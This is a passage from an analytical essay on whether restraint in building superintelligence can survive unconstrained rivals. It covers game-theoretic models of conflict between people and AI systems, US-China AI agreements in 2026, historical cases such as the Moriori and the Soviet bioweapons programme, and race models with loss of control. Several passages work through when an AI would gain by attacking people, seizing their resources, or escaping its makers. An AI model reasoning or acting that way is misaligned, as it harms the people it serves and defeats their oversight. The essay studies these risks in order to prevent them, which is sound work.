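The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein start from this problem in *AI Rights for Human Safety*. They treat people and AI systems with different goals as players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

The following numbers are only an illustration. The first in each pair is what people get, and the second is what the AI gets.

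| | AI leaves people alone | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| People leave AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| People attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5 by attacking and 3 by keeping the peace. If people attack, it gets 1 by fighting back and nothing otherwise. So it attacks in either case, and people reason the same way. Both get 1 when they could have had 3.

Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. They doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough on its own, because the AI would have little reason to trust people to respect it. Contracts are different because both sides profit from them. People and AI systems could begin with small deals, in which neither would lose much if the other cheated, and going to war would end all future deals.

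Suppose trade is worth an extra g to each side as long as both keep the peace. Peace now pays each of them 3 + g, which beats the 5 from a surprise attack if g is more than 2. It no longer makes sense to attack a peaceful partner. It still makes sense to attack one who is about to attack, however, so each side has to be fairly confident about the other. If p is the chance that the other side will keep the peace, peace is the better choice when p(3 + g) > 5p + (1 − p), or

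p > 1 / (g − 1)

| Value of trade | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
| 2 | 100% |

When trade is very valuable, even rivals that distrust each other should keep the peace. As its value falls towards 2, each side needs to be almost certain that the other won't attack, and below 2 even certainty isn't enough to keep the peace. A more powerful AI also gains more from attacking. If it could expect 8 from a surprise attack, trade would have to be worth more than 5 to it for peace to be the better choice.

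So bargaining depends on how much a superintelligence would gain by trading with people. The standard reason for optimism is comparative advantage, the principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by trading. Suppose that in an hour an AI can design 100 chips or inspect 50 machines, and a person can inspect one machine but can't design chips at all. In the time the AI takes to inspect one machine, it could design two chips, so it should be willing to pay a person up to the value of two chip designs for each inspection, even though it inspects 50 times faster.

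This reasoning assumes that the AI's time is scarce. If it can run another copy of itself for a dollar an hour, and that copy can do 50 inspections in that hour, the AI won't pay a person more than two cents per inspection, which is too little to live on. Trading with people would still be slightly better for the AI than ignoring them, but comparative advantage doesn't show that trade would be better than taking the land and electricity they use.

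Something like this happened around the Great Lakes of North America. For about 150 years, the Native nations there supplied furs to European traders and were valuable allies whenever one empire fought another. After the War of 1812, the United States no longer had much need for their furs or their military help. Within a few decades it had pushed many of them off their land, despite their treaties.

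Peaceful trade could even hasten the moment when an AI can do without people, because an AI that owns property can save up and buy the chips and power stations it would need. It might still obey the law to protect its dealings with other AI systems, which may not trust a partner that robs the weak. That is probably the best reason to expect rights to protect people once they have little to sell. But AI systems could make rules among themselves that don't protect people.

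A constrained superintelligence could trade with an unconstrained one on people's behalf. It would have much more to offer than people would, such as research, computing power or help against a third system, so trade between the two might stay valuable long after human labour had become worthless. The bargain would protect people only if their own superintelligence kept representing them, so they would still need to constrain it well.

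### What the United States and China have agreed

The bargaining so far has been between governments. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi agreed that a human must control any decision to use a nuclear weapon. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* treats this agreement as a modest starting point. Presidents Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, their September summit produced a plan for a channel between the two governments on AI safety. The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

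That summit came shortly after the heads of several American AI companies had called for slower development. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted experts who saw the calls as another attempt to contain China. US House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would mean losing the lead to China. Each side could therefore see a slowdown as a trick by the other or as an advantage for it.

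*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) assumes that China will reject any deal that keeps it permanently in second place. It concludes that the United States must be ready to threaten to throttle trade in order to get a deal under which both countries slow down. This resembles Goldstein and Salib's argument about AI rights, since in both cases trade gives the parties something to lose. It also fits the history of trade agreements, in which quick retaliation has helped sustain demanding commitments.

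The threat might instead persuade China that the experts in the Global Times were right. To avoid this, the United States would have to make clear that accepting the deal would end the pressure and that its own companies would slow down too. The same difficulty arises with an AI that expects people to switch it off however it behaves.

The threat of withholding chips could also weaken over time. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, compares American chip policies. If the United States strictly enforced its controls, its lead over Chinese firms in computing power would double from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027. By 2030 the lead could be seventeenfold if China struggled to make its own chips, but only fivefold if it succeeded. Opponents of tighter controls argue that they push China towards self-reliance. A country that no longer needs American chips has less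 to fear from losing access to them, just as an AI that no longer needs people has less reason to trade with them.

The United States increased the pressure days before Trump left for the third meeting, in Shenzhen. The Commerce Department issued a rule that, according to Rhodium Group, closes the loophole that let Chinese developers rent American computing power in overseas data centres.

On 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. They discussed superintelligence, but Trump said they hadn't gone into exactly what it meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They also differed on what governments should do about it. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted the technology to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects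 global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

The most specific commitment concerns armed force. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that superintelligence should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

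Bessent's wording leaves open which actions are major and how much a human must do to count as involved. For example, an officer who has ten seconds to approve a list of 500 targets is involved in some sense. Herbert Lin of Stanford University, whom the Modern War Institute's essay cites, has complained that promises to keep humans in the loop often don't make clear whether they cover assessing warnings of an incoming attack. Neither government appears to have said publicly how it would verify the other's compliance. Verification would be difficult because inspectors would have to look inside the other country's military command systems.

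The Shenzhen commitment on armed force, like the one from 2024, covers only how states use AI. Under the terms Bessent described, either country could build a superintelligence with any constraints or none, as long as a human took part in the decision to attack with it.

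## Has a constrained party ever lost outright to a rival that refused the constraint?

If nobody can deter an unconstrained rival or bargain with it, the constrained side has to survive alongside it. The successful precedents can't show how badly that might go, because the side that accepted the constraint did well each time. Any evidence has to come from cases where someone kept a limit, or seriously considered keeping one, even though a rival might not.

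A historical defeat matches the one people fear for a constrained superintelligence only if one side limited itself to reduce danger, a rival rejected that limit, the difference decided the outcome, and the losers could not resist or recover. People who lost a war have often lacked a weapon that the winners had, but usually because they were poor or had never seen it, rather than by choice.

### Did the Mamluks scorn the gun?

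The Mamluk sultanate, founded by soldiers who seized power in Egypt in 1250, certainly lost outright to the Ottomans, who defeated its army at Marj Dabiq in northern Syria on 24 August 1516. The sultan, Qansuh al-Ghawri, died there. The Ottomans won again outside Cairo in January 1517 and hanged his successor in April.

The historian David Ayalon gave the classic explanation in *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom* (1956), where he argued that the Mamluks were too proud to use firearms. The Mamluk elite were horsemen who trained for years with bow and lance. A gunner needed about a week's training and fought on foot. Ayalon argued that the horsemen thought this was beneath them, so the sultans gave guns to people of low status, but too late.

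One incident fits this account very well. In February 1498 a young sultan allowed Faraj Allah, who commanded his 500 black slave gunners, to wear clothes reserved for the Mamluk elite and to marry a white Circassian slave. The Mamluks killed Faraj Allah and 50 of his men, and lost two of their own. The sultan's advisers then persuaded him to stop giving guns to black slaves.

But other Mamluk rulers kept adopting guns. The governor of Damascus trained a large unit of black gunners that same summer. Al-Ghawri sent 500 more to Arabia in 1503, raised another infantry unit with guns to fight the Portuguese, and ordered 200 cannon to Alexandria a few months before his death. Robert Irwin, another historian of the Mamluks, challenged Ayalon in a 2004 essay. Critics who side with Irwin point out that nobody's cavalry used guns on horseback at the time, because a rider couldn't reload. A professional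 archer could also shoot six arrows in the minute a gunner needed for one shot, so making the horsemen dismount and give up their bows would have been wasteful. *Mounted Archery and Firearms*, an essay in the journal Vulcan, criticizes Ayalon for never examining the technology of either weapon, and questions whether the Mamluks' archery was inferior at all. The Mamluks had won the major battles of an earlier war against the Ottomans, in 1485–91, even though the Ottomans already had many gunners.

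The critics attribute the defeat mainly to shortages. Most of the region's timber, iron and copper lay to the north, and the Ottomans controlled much of it. Al-Ghawri's architect sent him rocks from Aqaba that were supposed to contain copper but had hardly any, and from 1507 the sultan got copper and wood from the Ottomans. The elite cavalry had also shrunk, from about 12,000 men in the fourteenth century to perhaps 4,000 to 6,000 in the fifteenth.

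At Marj Dabiq the Mamluks had 25 to 30 cannon, according to a Venetian consul. The Ottomans reportedly had 300 wagons carrying guns, chained together as a moving fortress, with 10,000 foot soldiers behind them. The wagon count may be exaggerated, since a chronicler in Damascus who saw the army arrive that autumn counted 30 wagons and 20 wheeled forts. The Mamluk governor of Aleppo also deserted during the battle, so the Ottoman advantage in guns may not have been the only reason the Mamluks lost.

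The critics seem to have the better case, and if they are right, there was hardly any constraint. Even if Ayalon was right, the horsemen were protecting their own status, not trying to make anybody safer.

The Mamluks had too little time to adapt after losing at Marj Dabiq. Their new sultan understood what had beaten them and ordered 100 gun wagons of his own, but the Ottomans defeated him only five months after the first battle. The Safavids of Iran had lost to the same tactics in 1514, but unlike the Mamluks, they had somewhere to retreat while they rearmed. They withdrew to the Iranian plateau, destroyed the crops behind them, and copied the wagons, which they used to beat the Uzbeks in 1528.

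### The people who would not kill

The Moriori are a Polynesian people of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres east of New Zealand's South Island. According to their tradition, a man called Nunuku-whenua forced his way between two warring clans and forbade them ever to kill again. *The British*, an entry in Te Ara, New Zealand's official encyclopedia, dates this to 24 generations before 1835. Moriori still fought over quarrels, but with long staffs, and they stopped when somebody drew blood.

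In November and December 1835, a European ship brought about 900 people from two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, to the Chathams in two voyages, according to Te Ara's *Chatham Islands*. Enemies had driven them out of their homeland during the Musket Wars, which spread through New Zealand after Māori began buying guns from Europeans. They chose the Chathams partly because of Nunuku's law. RNZ's history programme *Moriori* quotes one of them recalling reports that the islanders were numerous but "do not understand how to fight, and have no weapons".

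The Moriori fed the newcomers and nursed those who had fallen ill on the crowded ship. When armed parties began walking through the islands and claiming the land, nearly 1,000 Moriori met to decide what to do. The younger men pointed out that the Moriori outnumbered the invaders two to one, and thought they would win even if many of them died. The elders Torea and Tapata replied that Nunuku's law allowed no exceptions. After three days the elders prevailed, and the Moriori decided to offer to share the islands. The invaders attacked before the Moriori could make the offer.

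New Zealand Parliament's *Moriori Claims Settlement Act 2021* (2021) states that the invaders then killed around 300 people, about a sixth of the population, and enslaved the rest. They also forbade Moriori to marry one another. Moriori elders later named 226 men and women whom the invaders had killed, and many more who had died of *kongenge*, or despair. RNZ puts the deaths from despair at 1,336, and the NZ Herald at 1,366. The lower figure is probably right, because adding it to the 226 killed gives 1,562, close to the 1,561 deaths that Te Ara counts between 1835 and 1863. European diseases caused many of those deaths. Only 101 Moriori were left in 1862.

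People still dispute what to call the events of 1835. Newshub's *Iwi calls Moriori 'conquered and subjugated' in modern-day land battle* (2018) quotes the chair of a Ngāti Mutunga trust, who considers them a conquest, and the Moriori negotiator Maui Solomon, who answers that there can be no conquest without a fight. Te Ao Māori News' *Moriori accuses Crown of not being neutral on issues with Ngati Mutunga* reported in March 2026 that the two sides were still arguing over redress. Ngāti Mutunga also questioned the accuracy of the official history while Parliament was considering it, but the committee stood by the account (New Zealand Parliament, *Moriori Claims Settlement Bill*). Brett's *'The miserable remnant of this ill-used people'* (2015) argues that it was genocide, and that contact with Britain and Australia gave the invaders both the weapons and the racial ideas behind it. Wheeler's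 *Portrayals of the Moriori People* (2016) finds Michael King's standard history, published in 1989, selective, but mainly in how it treats earlier European writers, so the criticism hardly affects its account of 1835.

The Moriori might not have survived even if they had fought. The invaders had muskets and years of experience in war, and many mainland tribes that resisted muskets without having any also suffered terribly. But Nunuku's law probably decided the outcome, or came close, because it ruled out the one defence the young men thought would work and had helped to attract the invaders.

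A constraint can reassure a rival only if the rival believes in it, and the Moriori may also have lost the benefit of their restraint because the invaders didn't know about it. According to Moriori sources, two Ngāti Tama chiefs came upon the great meeting and left before it ended. RNZ suggests that the chiefs saw a thousand people debating an attack, and that the invaders may have struck first in self-defence.

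Of all the cases here, this comes closest to a yes on all four questions. Nunuku made his law to stop a war, so it counts as a safety constraint, although it restrained people's conduct rather than a particular technology. The Moriori survived as a people and have recovered some of what they lost. Much of that depended on a government more powerful than either side, which acted very late. It annexed the islands in 1842, ended the slavery in 1863, and in 1870 its land court gave the Moriori less than 3% of the land. If a superintelligence won outright, there might be no stronger power to intervene, even late.

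### A secret programme the size of an industry

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the best-documented modern case of a great power secretly breaking a safety constraint that its rival kept. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the Soviet leadership approved an enormous expansion of the programme at the end of 1971. A few months later, the Soviet Union signed the convention banning such weapons, which made the programme illegal when it came into force in March 1975.

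Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, plus a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight plants were ready for wartime and together could have started producing thousands of tons of agent within a year of an order. *Biological Weapons*, an online guide from the Federation of American Scientists, estimates that the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people at its peak.

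The Soviet Union had been breaking the convention for 14 years when Western governments found out in 1989, after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's main laboratories, defected to Britain. The convention had no provision for inspections, because the United States and the Soviet Union had removed one from the British draft. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed bad meat. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) describes how Western governments had closed intelligence desks and lost their experts after Nixon renounced biological weapons, because they were convinced that only the size of the explosion mattered. A senior British official was still calling the biological threat "nebulous" in 1979. American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow about the programme on as many as 15 occasions in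 1990 and 1991, without success, and Russia admitted it only in 1992.

The American example did not persuade the Soviet Union to stop its biological weapons programme. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes much of the programme's expansion to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who saw that the generals would pay for the modern biology that his country lacked. Distrust also mattered. Journalists had watched the Americans destroy their stocks, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, but he complained that the visit was superficial. Officers of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told the programme's scientists that the American programme was continuing. The United States had encouraged this belief by using a double agent to pass on false reports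 of a secret programme until the middle of 1971. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and scientists about the deception and concluded that it made no difference to the Soviet decision.

The Soviet Union gained very little that it could use from its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg reports that its spray tanks and bomblets were for aircraft that couldn't reach the United States, apart from Alaska. The FAS guide lists long-range missiles among the means of delivery, but Leitenberg found no evidence of a biological warhead on an intercontinental missile. The weapons could have done dreadful harm in Europe or China, but using them against NATO would have risked a nuclear reply. Soviet commanders rated nuclear weapons so much more highly that, according to one scientist in the biological programme, they considered closing it in the late 1960s. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization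 in the Soviet Union* confirms that the Soviet Union never used its biological weapons.

The constraint was real, safety was one motive among several, and a rival rejected the constraint without winning. The United States didn't know about the breach for 14 years, so it couldn't have responded during that time. If biological weapons had been decisive on their own, Pasechnik's defection would have come too late. The United States was safe only because it was lucky enough to have another weapon that the breach didn't affect.

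### Japan leaves the naval treaties

Japan broke its naval limits much more openly. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed it three tons of battleships for every five that Britain or the United States had, and a treaty signed in London in 1930 limited its smaller warships as well. The limits were partly a safety measure, meant to prevent an arms race that might lead to war, and partly a way to save money. Japan had already cheated on the size of its cruisers. In December 1934 it gave the required two years' notice that it was leaving the Washington treaty, and in November 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship of about 64,000 tons, compared with the treaty's limit of 35,000.

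Keeping to the rules did put the Americans at some disadvantage. They had designed two new battleships within the 35,000-ton limit, with armour against 14-inch shells. When Japan wouldn't agree to limit its guns to 14 inches, the Americans fitted 16-inch guns to the two ships, but it was too late to thicken the armour to match.

But the other powers had prepared for this. A new treaty in 1936 contained an escalator clause that let them exceed the limits if an outsider did, and in 1938 they used it to raise the maximum to 45,000 tons. In 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70%.

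Japan won a string of victories in the first six months after Pearl Harbor and then lost the war. Aircraft carriers mattered much more than battleships, and the American economy was around five times larger than Japan's. The battleship *Yamato* fired its main guns at enemy ships in only one battle before American aircraft sank it in April 1945. Katō Tomosaburō, Japan's navy minister in 1922, had accepted the Washington Naval Treaty because he thought Japan could never win a shipbuilding race against the United States. His successors helped start that race by leaving the treaty.

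This is encouraging for a constrained side that is richer than its rivals. If the constraint keeps the richer side from pulling ahead, a rival that breaks it may only worsen its own position. But the Americans could respond by dropping the limit, and a 45,000-ton battleship was no more dangerous to its own crew than a 35,000-ton one. A side that dropped its constraints on a superintelligence to catch up would bring back the danger the constraints were meant to prevent.

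### The bomb that Truman would not go without

In 1949 the United States had to decide whether to refrain from developing a hydrogen bomb before it knew whether the Soviet Union would do the same. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb that August, sooner than most American officials had expected. Edward Teller and others wanted a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which might be hundreds of times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

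In October 1949 the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, met to consider a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. No one yet knew how to make one work. The eight who attended unanimously advised against the programme. Six of them also said that the United States should never build the bomb, because there was no limit to the destruction it could cause and it might become a "weapon of genocide". The other two, the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build one. They thought that outsiders could detect a test, so no country would be able to complete a bomb in secret.

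The advisers answered the fear of losing by arguing that if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb and used it, the United States could do comparable damage in return with its large stock of ordinary atomic bombs. They also recommended making more atomic bombs, so they were asking the country to do without one weapon rather than to fall behind in general.

Truman disagreed. On 31 January 1950 he met three senior advisers for seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build the bomb. They said yes, and he replied that in that case there was no choice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the bomb while the United States did not. Congress and the press were also pushing him to build it. A few days later he told his staff that the country needed the bomb if only to bargain with the Russians.

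Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, reconsidered the American decision to develop the hydrogen bomb in his book *The Advisors* (1976). The United States exploded a device of about 10 megatons in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 400 kilotons, partly powered by fusion, in August 1953, and its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955. York concluded that if the Americans had waited for the 1953 test before making a serious effort, they would still have had a multi-megaton bomb by the mid-1950s, at worst a little after the Soviets. In the meantime they would have had a fission bomb of about 500 kilotons, which they had also tested in November 1952. They would also have had far more weapons, since in 1955 the United States had more than 2,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 200.

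A fair objection is that York had the benefit of hindsight. Truman didn't know how far the Soviets had got, and they had been working on fusion bombs since before his decision. His restraint wouldn't have stopped them either. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bombs, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have seen an American pause as either a trick or a sign of stupidity. Soviet officials reacted in much the same way two decades later, when Nixon renounced biological weapons.

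York argued that the United States could safely have waited to build the hydrogen bomb. That holds even if the Soviets would not have waited, as long as the United States could have caught up before they turned the new bomb into a victory. York was probably right, because the Soviets would have needed years to build dozens of bombs and enough aircraft to deliver them, and then to find a way to escape retaliation. A constrained superintelligence would also have to catch up before its rival could win, but that might leave it only weeks.

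### Four years alone with the bomb

If any country in modern times has had the chance to win outright, it was the United States, which was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945 to August 1949.

Some people wanted the United States to use its atomic monopoly to stop rivals from building the bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country make atomic weapons unless that country was a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Some Americans still favored a preventive attack after the monopoly ended. In 1950 the head of the Air War College, Orvil Anderson, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force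 suspended him, and on 1 September Truman said publicly that the country didn't believe in preventive war.

Many Americans found the idea repugnant, but there was also a practical objection. The historian David Rosenberg found that the United States had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and only 50 two years later. None of the 50 was assembled, and assembling one took 39 men more than two days. In May 1949 a committee of officers estimated that a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities might kill 2.7 million people but would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or prevent the Red Army from overrunning Western Europe.

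The United States could also give up its nuclear monopoly in return for a system that bound everybody, and it proposed this at the United Nations in June 1946, in the Baruch Plan. An international body would have controlled the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear work. No country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The United States would have handed over its bombs in stages, and only once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the United States was still armed, while the Soviet version would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

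The Baruch Plan had effectively failed by the end of the year. Hatz reports that researchers blame the growing hostility of the Cold War, worries about sovereignty, too much secrecy and domestic politics. She also describes one scholar's comparison with the much more successful Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. By then each superpower could destroy the other, so both gained from keeping the bomb away from everybody else. If that is right, the plan came too early, because only one side had anything to give up.

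The American nuclear monopoly is evidence that winning outright is hard, though it isn't quite a case of a constrained party, since nobody adopted the plan and the Americans went on building bombs. The United States was the only country with the most powerful weapon in history for four years, chose not to attack, and might not have won easily if it had. A country with the only superintelligence might have the same scruples, but it would be less likely to face a shortage like that of the early bombs, because it could make thousands of copies of its system in the time a team of 39 men needed to assemble one bomb.

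### Guns in a country without rivals

Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and within a few decades Japanese smiths were making them in great numbers. After the Tokugawa shoguns took control in the early seventeenth century, they licensed the gunsmiths, and production fell. Noel Perrin, a professor of English, made this episode famous in *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He described a country that mastered a dangerous technology and then chose to return to the sword, and he thought it held a lesson for the nuclear age.

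Historians of Japan have been much less impressed. Regional lords kept companies of gunners and stores of weapons throughout the period, and farmers owned many guns, which they used to keep boar and deer off their crops. Demand fell mostly because the wars had ended. The shoguns did restrict who could make guns, but they did so to keep potential rebels weak. The Japanese case on Maas's list of abandoned technologies is therefore weaker than it looks.

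Whatever restraint Japan showed lasted because no foreign power tested it for more than two centuries. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four American warships, two of them steamers. The shogun's government had nothing that could stop them, and when Perry came back with a larger fleet in 1854, it signed a treaty that opened two ports. Other unequal treaties followed, and the shogunate fell in 1868.

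Japan had missed the steam engine and modern naval guns, partly because the shoguns had banned large ships and most contact with Europe. More muskets wouldn't have helped. Japan was humiliated but not conquered, and it had about fifty years to recover before it defeated Russia in 1905. If the first foreign fleet had come to annex the country rather than trade with it, Japan might not have had that time.

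### How much can so few cases show?

The Moriori probably lost by keeping a constraint that a rival refused. The modern cases here, however, all fit the claim that no modern safety constraint has faced a rival able to win by refusing it. So does the Partial Test Ban, which France and China ignored without catching up with the superpowers.

There are very few cases in which one side kept to a constraint and its rival rejected it. Rivals rejected the biological weapons convention, the naval limits and the test ban, and the side that kept to the rules did not lose outright in any of the three. But if the true chance of losing outright in such a case were 63%, three cases would still pass without a loss about 5% of the time, because 0.37<sup>3</sup> is about 0.05. So even if these three were a fair sample, they could not rule out a high risk of losing outright.

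They aren't a fair sample, either. The breach could not have won the contest in any of the three, so they provide almost no evidence about what happens when it can. The absence of such a case has two possible explanations, with opposite implications. One is the selection problem that Downs and colleagues raised, since states may turn down constraints that could lose them the contest. Truman did this with the hydrogen bomb, based only on the possibility that the Soviets could build one. The other is that modern weapons hardly ever let anybody win outright, for which the American monopoly is the best evidence. That would be reassuring about superintelligence only if superintelligence is like other weapons in this respect, which is in dispute.

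People who favour restraint can fairly add that fear of losing has misled governments before. If York was right, the United States could have waited for years without serious danger. They can also point out that the Moriori law allowed no exceptions, even for survival, while every modern constraint had a way out. The naval powers had their escalator clause, and the members of the test ban could withdraw at three months' notice. This makes the Moriori a poor guide to constraints that people can lift in an emergency. But a way out helps only a party that sees the danger in time, and the United States didn't see the Soviet germ programme for 14 years.

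| Case | Was there a real constraint? | Was it for safety? | Did a rival reject it? | Did that decide the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamluks and firearms, 1516–17 | Doubtful | No | The Ottomans used guns freely | Guns helped, but shortages explain more than scorn |
| Moriori law against killing, 1835 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Ban on biological weapons, from 1972 | Yes | Partly | Yes, in secret | No |
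| Naval limits, 1922–36 | Yes | Partly | Yes, mostly in the open | No |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | No, Truman turned it down | Yes, as proposed | The Soviet Union was already at work | Never tested; York thought waiting was safe |
| US monopoly and Baruch Plan, 1945–49 | No, nobody adopted the plan | Yes, as proposed | Yes | No |
| Tokugawa limits on guns, to 1853 | Partly | Mostly to prevent revolt | No rival tested it until 1853 | No |

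## Do the differences show that restraint must fail?

None of the rivals that refused the limits in those cases had to fear losing its country to its own weapons. The anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk was deadly, but it could not take over the Soviet government. A state that builds a superintelligence without constraints does have to fear this, because it may finish first and then lose control of what it has built. In that case, it would have gained nothing by refusing the constraints.

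Not all the differences between superintelligence and earlier technologies count against restraint. A superintelligence can act for itself, which makes it harder to constrain than a warhead but also makes an unconstrained one much less attractive to own.

### Why the winner of a race might lose

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reasons for racing to build it are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that the first state with a superintelligence could overpower every other state, even those with nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments know this and care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument.

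If both are true, rival governments would have the motive for sabotage that mutual assured AI malfunction relies on, and might attack the data centres. The racing state would be safe from attack if its rivals didn't understand what was coming, but then it would have nobody to race against. It could try to work in secret, but a project of that size is very hard to hide. Or its rivals might not attack because they thought they could win, but then the race would be close and nobody would have much time for safety.

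A state that avoided war would still have to control the system it built. A system that could overpower every foreign army could probably overpower its owner's army too. To win before anyone could respond, it would also have to improve extremely quickly, which would leave its makers little time to develop new ways of controlling it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the makers are more likely to lose control in the kind of world where racing seems worthwhile, though they don't estimate how likely. Even success could be bad for a democracy, because the few people in charge of the system would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies.

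This argument depends on superintelligence giving a decisive advantage to whoever builds it first. Someone who expects only gradual advantages can reject the argument, but also has less reason to worry about coming second.

### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Katzke and Futerman think the contest over superintelligence is a trust dilemma, or assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other holds back, and races only if it expects the other to race. People who think a race is inevitable often have in mind a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

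Which game it is depends on the chance of losing control. Suppose, purely for illustration, that two states each value winning at 100, mutual restraint at 60, and a loss of control at −400, no matter who loses control. If a state that races has a chance q of losing control, racing against a restrained rival is worth

100(1 − q) − 400q = 100 − 500q

This is more than 60 only if q is below 8%, in which case the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. If q is above 8%, neither state wants to race against a rival that is holding back.

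The rival might race, though. Suppose that losing to a rival that keeps control is worth 0, and that two racers are equally likely to win and no more likely to lose control than one would be. If q is 20%, a state can expect the following:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 60 | −80 |
| State races | 0 | −40 |

The state does best by copying its rival. Two states that distrust each other could therefore end up with −40 each, even though both would have preferred 60 and neither wanted to dominate the other.

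Holding back is the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is more than

p = 50(1 − q) / (10 + 450q)

| Chance of losing control | Confidence needed that the rival will hold back |
|---|---|
| 5% | No confidence is enough |
| 8% | 100% |
| 10% | 82% |
| 15% | 55% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 24% |

Unlike an ordinary weapon, which gets harder to give up as it becomes more powerful, a superintelligence gets easier to give up as it becomes more dangerous to its owner, provided that both sides recognise the danger. Katzke and Futerman conclude that inspections could be far from perfect and still prevent a race. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, one state gets 2 and the other gets 0. If the state that races gets the 2, holding back becomes the better choice once a state sees about an 11% chance that its rival will hold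 back too. Their table gives the 2 to the state that holds back, but this seems to be a slip, because holding back would then be best whatever the rival did.

The risk would probably rise if both states raced, because each would cut corners. With the numbers above, if a second racer raised the risk from 20% to more than about 29%, a state would do better to drop out even if its rival kept racing.

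### One optimist can start a race

States may disagree about the chance of losing control, and nobody can measure it in advance. Suppose one state estimates it at 20% and the other at 3%. The optimistic state expects a payoff of 85 from racing against a restrained rival, so it races. The pessimistic state then expects −80 if it holds back and −40 if it races, so it races too, although it thinks both sides would be far better off if neither raced.

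A state can also race because it is wrong about how its rival sees the risk. If both states put the risk at 20% but each suspects that the other puts it at 3%, they will behave as if they disagreed.

More competitors make this worse, because the most optimistic one decides for everybody. If each competitor independently has a 20% chance of putting the risk below 8%, the chance that at least one does is 36% with two competitors and 89% with ten.

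Katzke and Futerman give an example of a state that races despite fearing the result. In their example, the United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10% chance it will lose control of it. But it thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build one and either lose control of it or use it to dominate the United States. It considers all these outcomes equally bad, so it builds the superintelligence. Inspections that reduced that 20% chance to 5% would reverse the decision, even if the United States got no better at controlling AI.

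The competitor that is behind may have the most to gain from ignoring the danger. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states and assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how bad they think a catastrophe would be and how far ahead the leader is, both may pause, both may race, or each may pause only if it trusts the other. The fourth outcome, which the paper calls subversion, is the one critics of restraint warn about. The leader pauses because it is ahead and fears a catastrophe, while the laggard races because it has a small chance of overtaking.

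### What if somebody builds it anyway?

The possibility of losing control can discourage people from building an unconstrained superintelligence, but it doesn't help a constrained superintelligence that already has to compete with one.

A system that has escaped its makers does not fear that they will lose control of it. It might hesitate to build a more powerful successor, because it could fail to control that successor as people failed to control it. That hesitation could slow it down, but people would already face a rival they had failed to prevent.

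If a reckless state loses control of its system, the escaped system threatens everyone, including the careful rival. This is why the loss counts as −400 for both states in the example.

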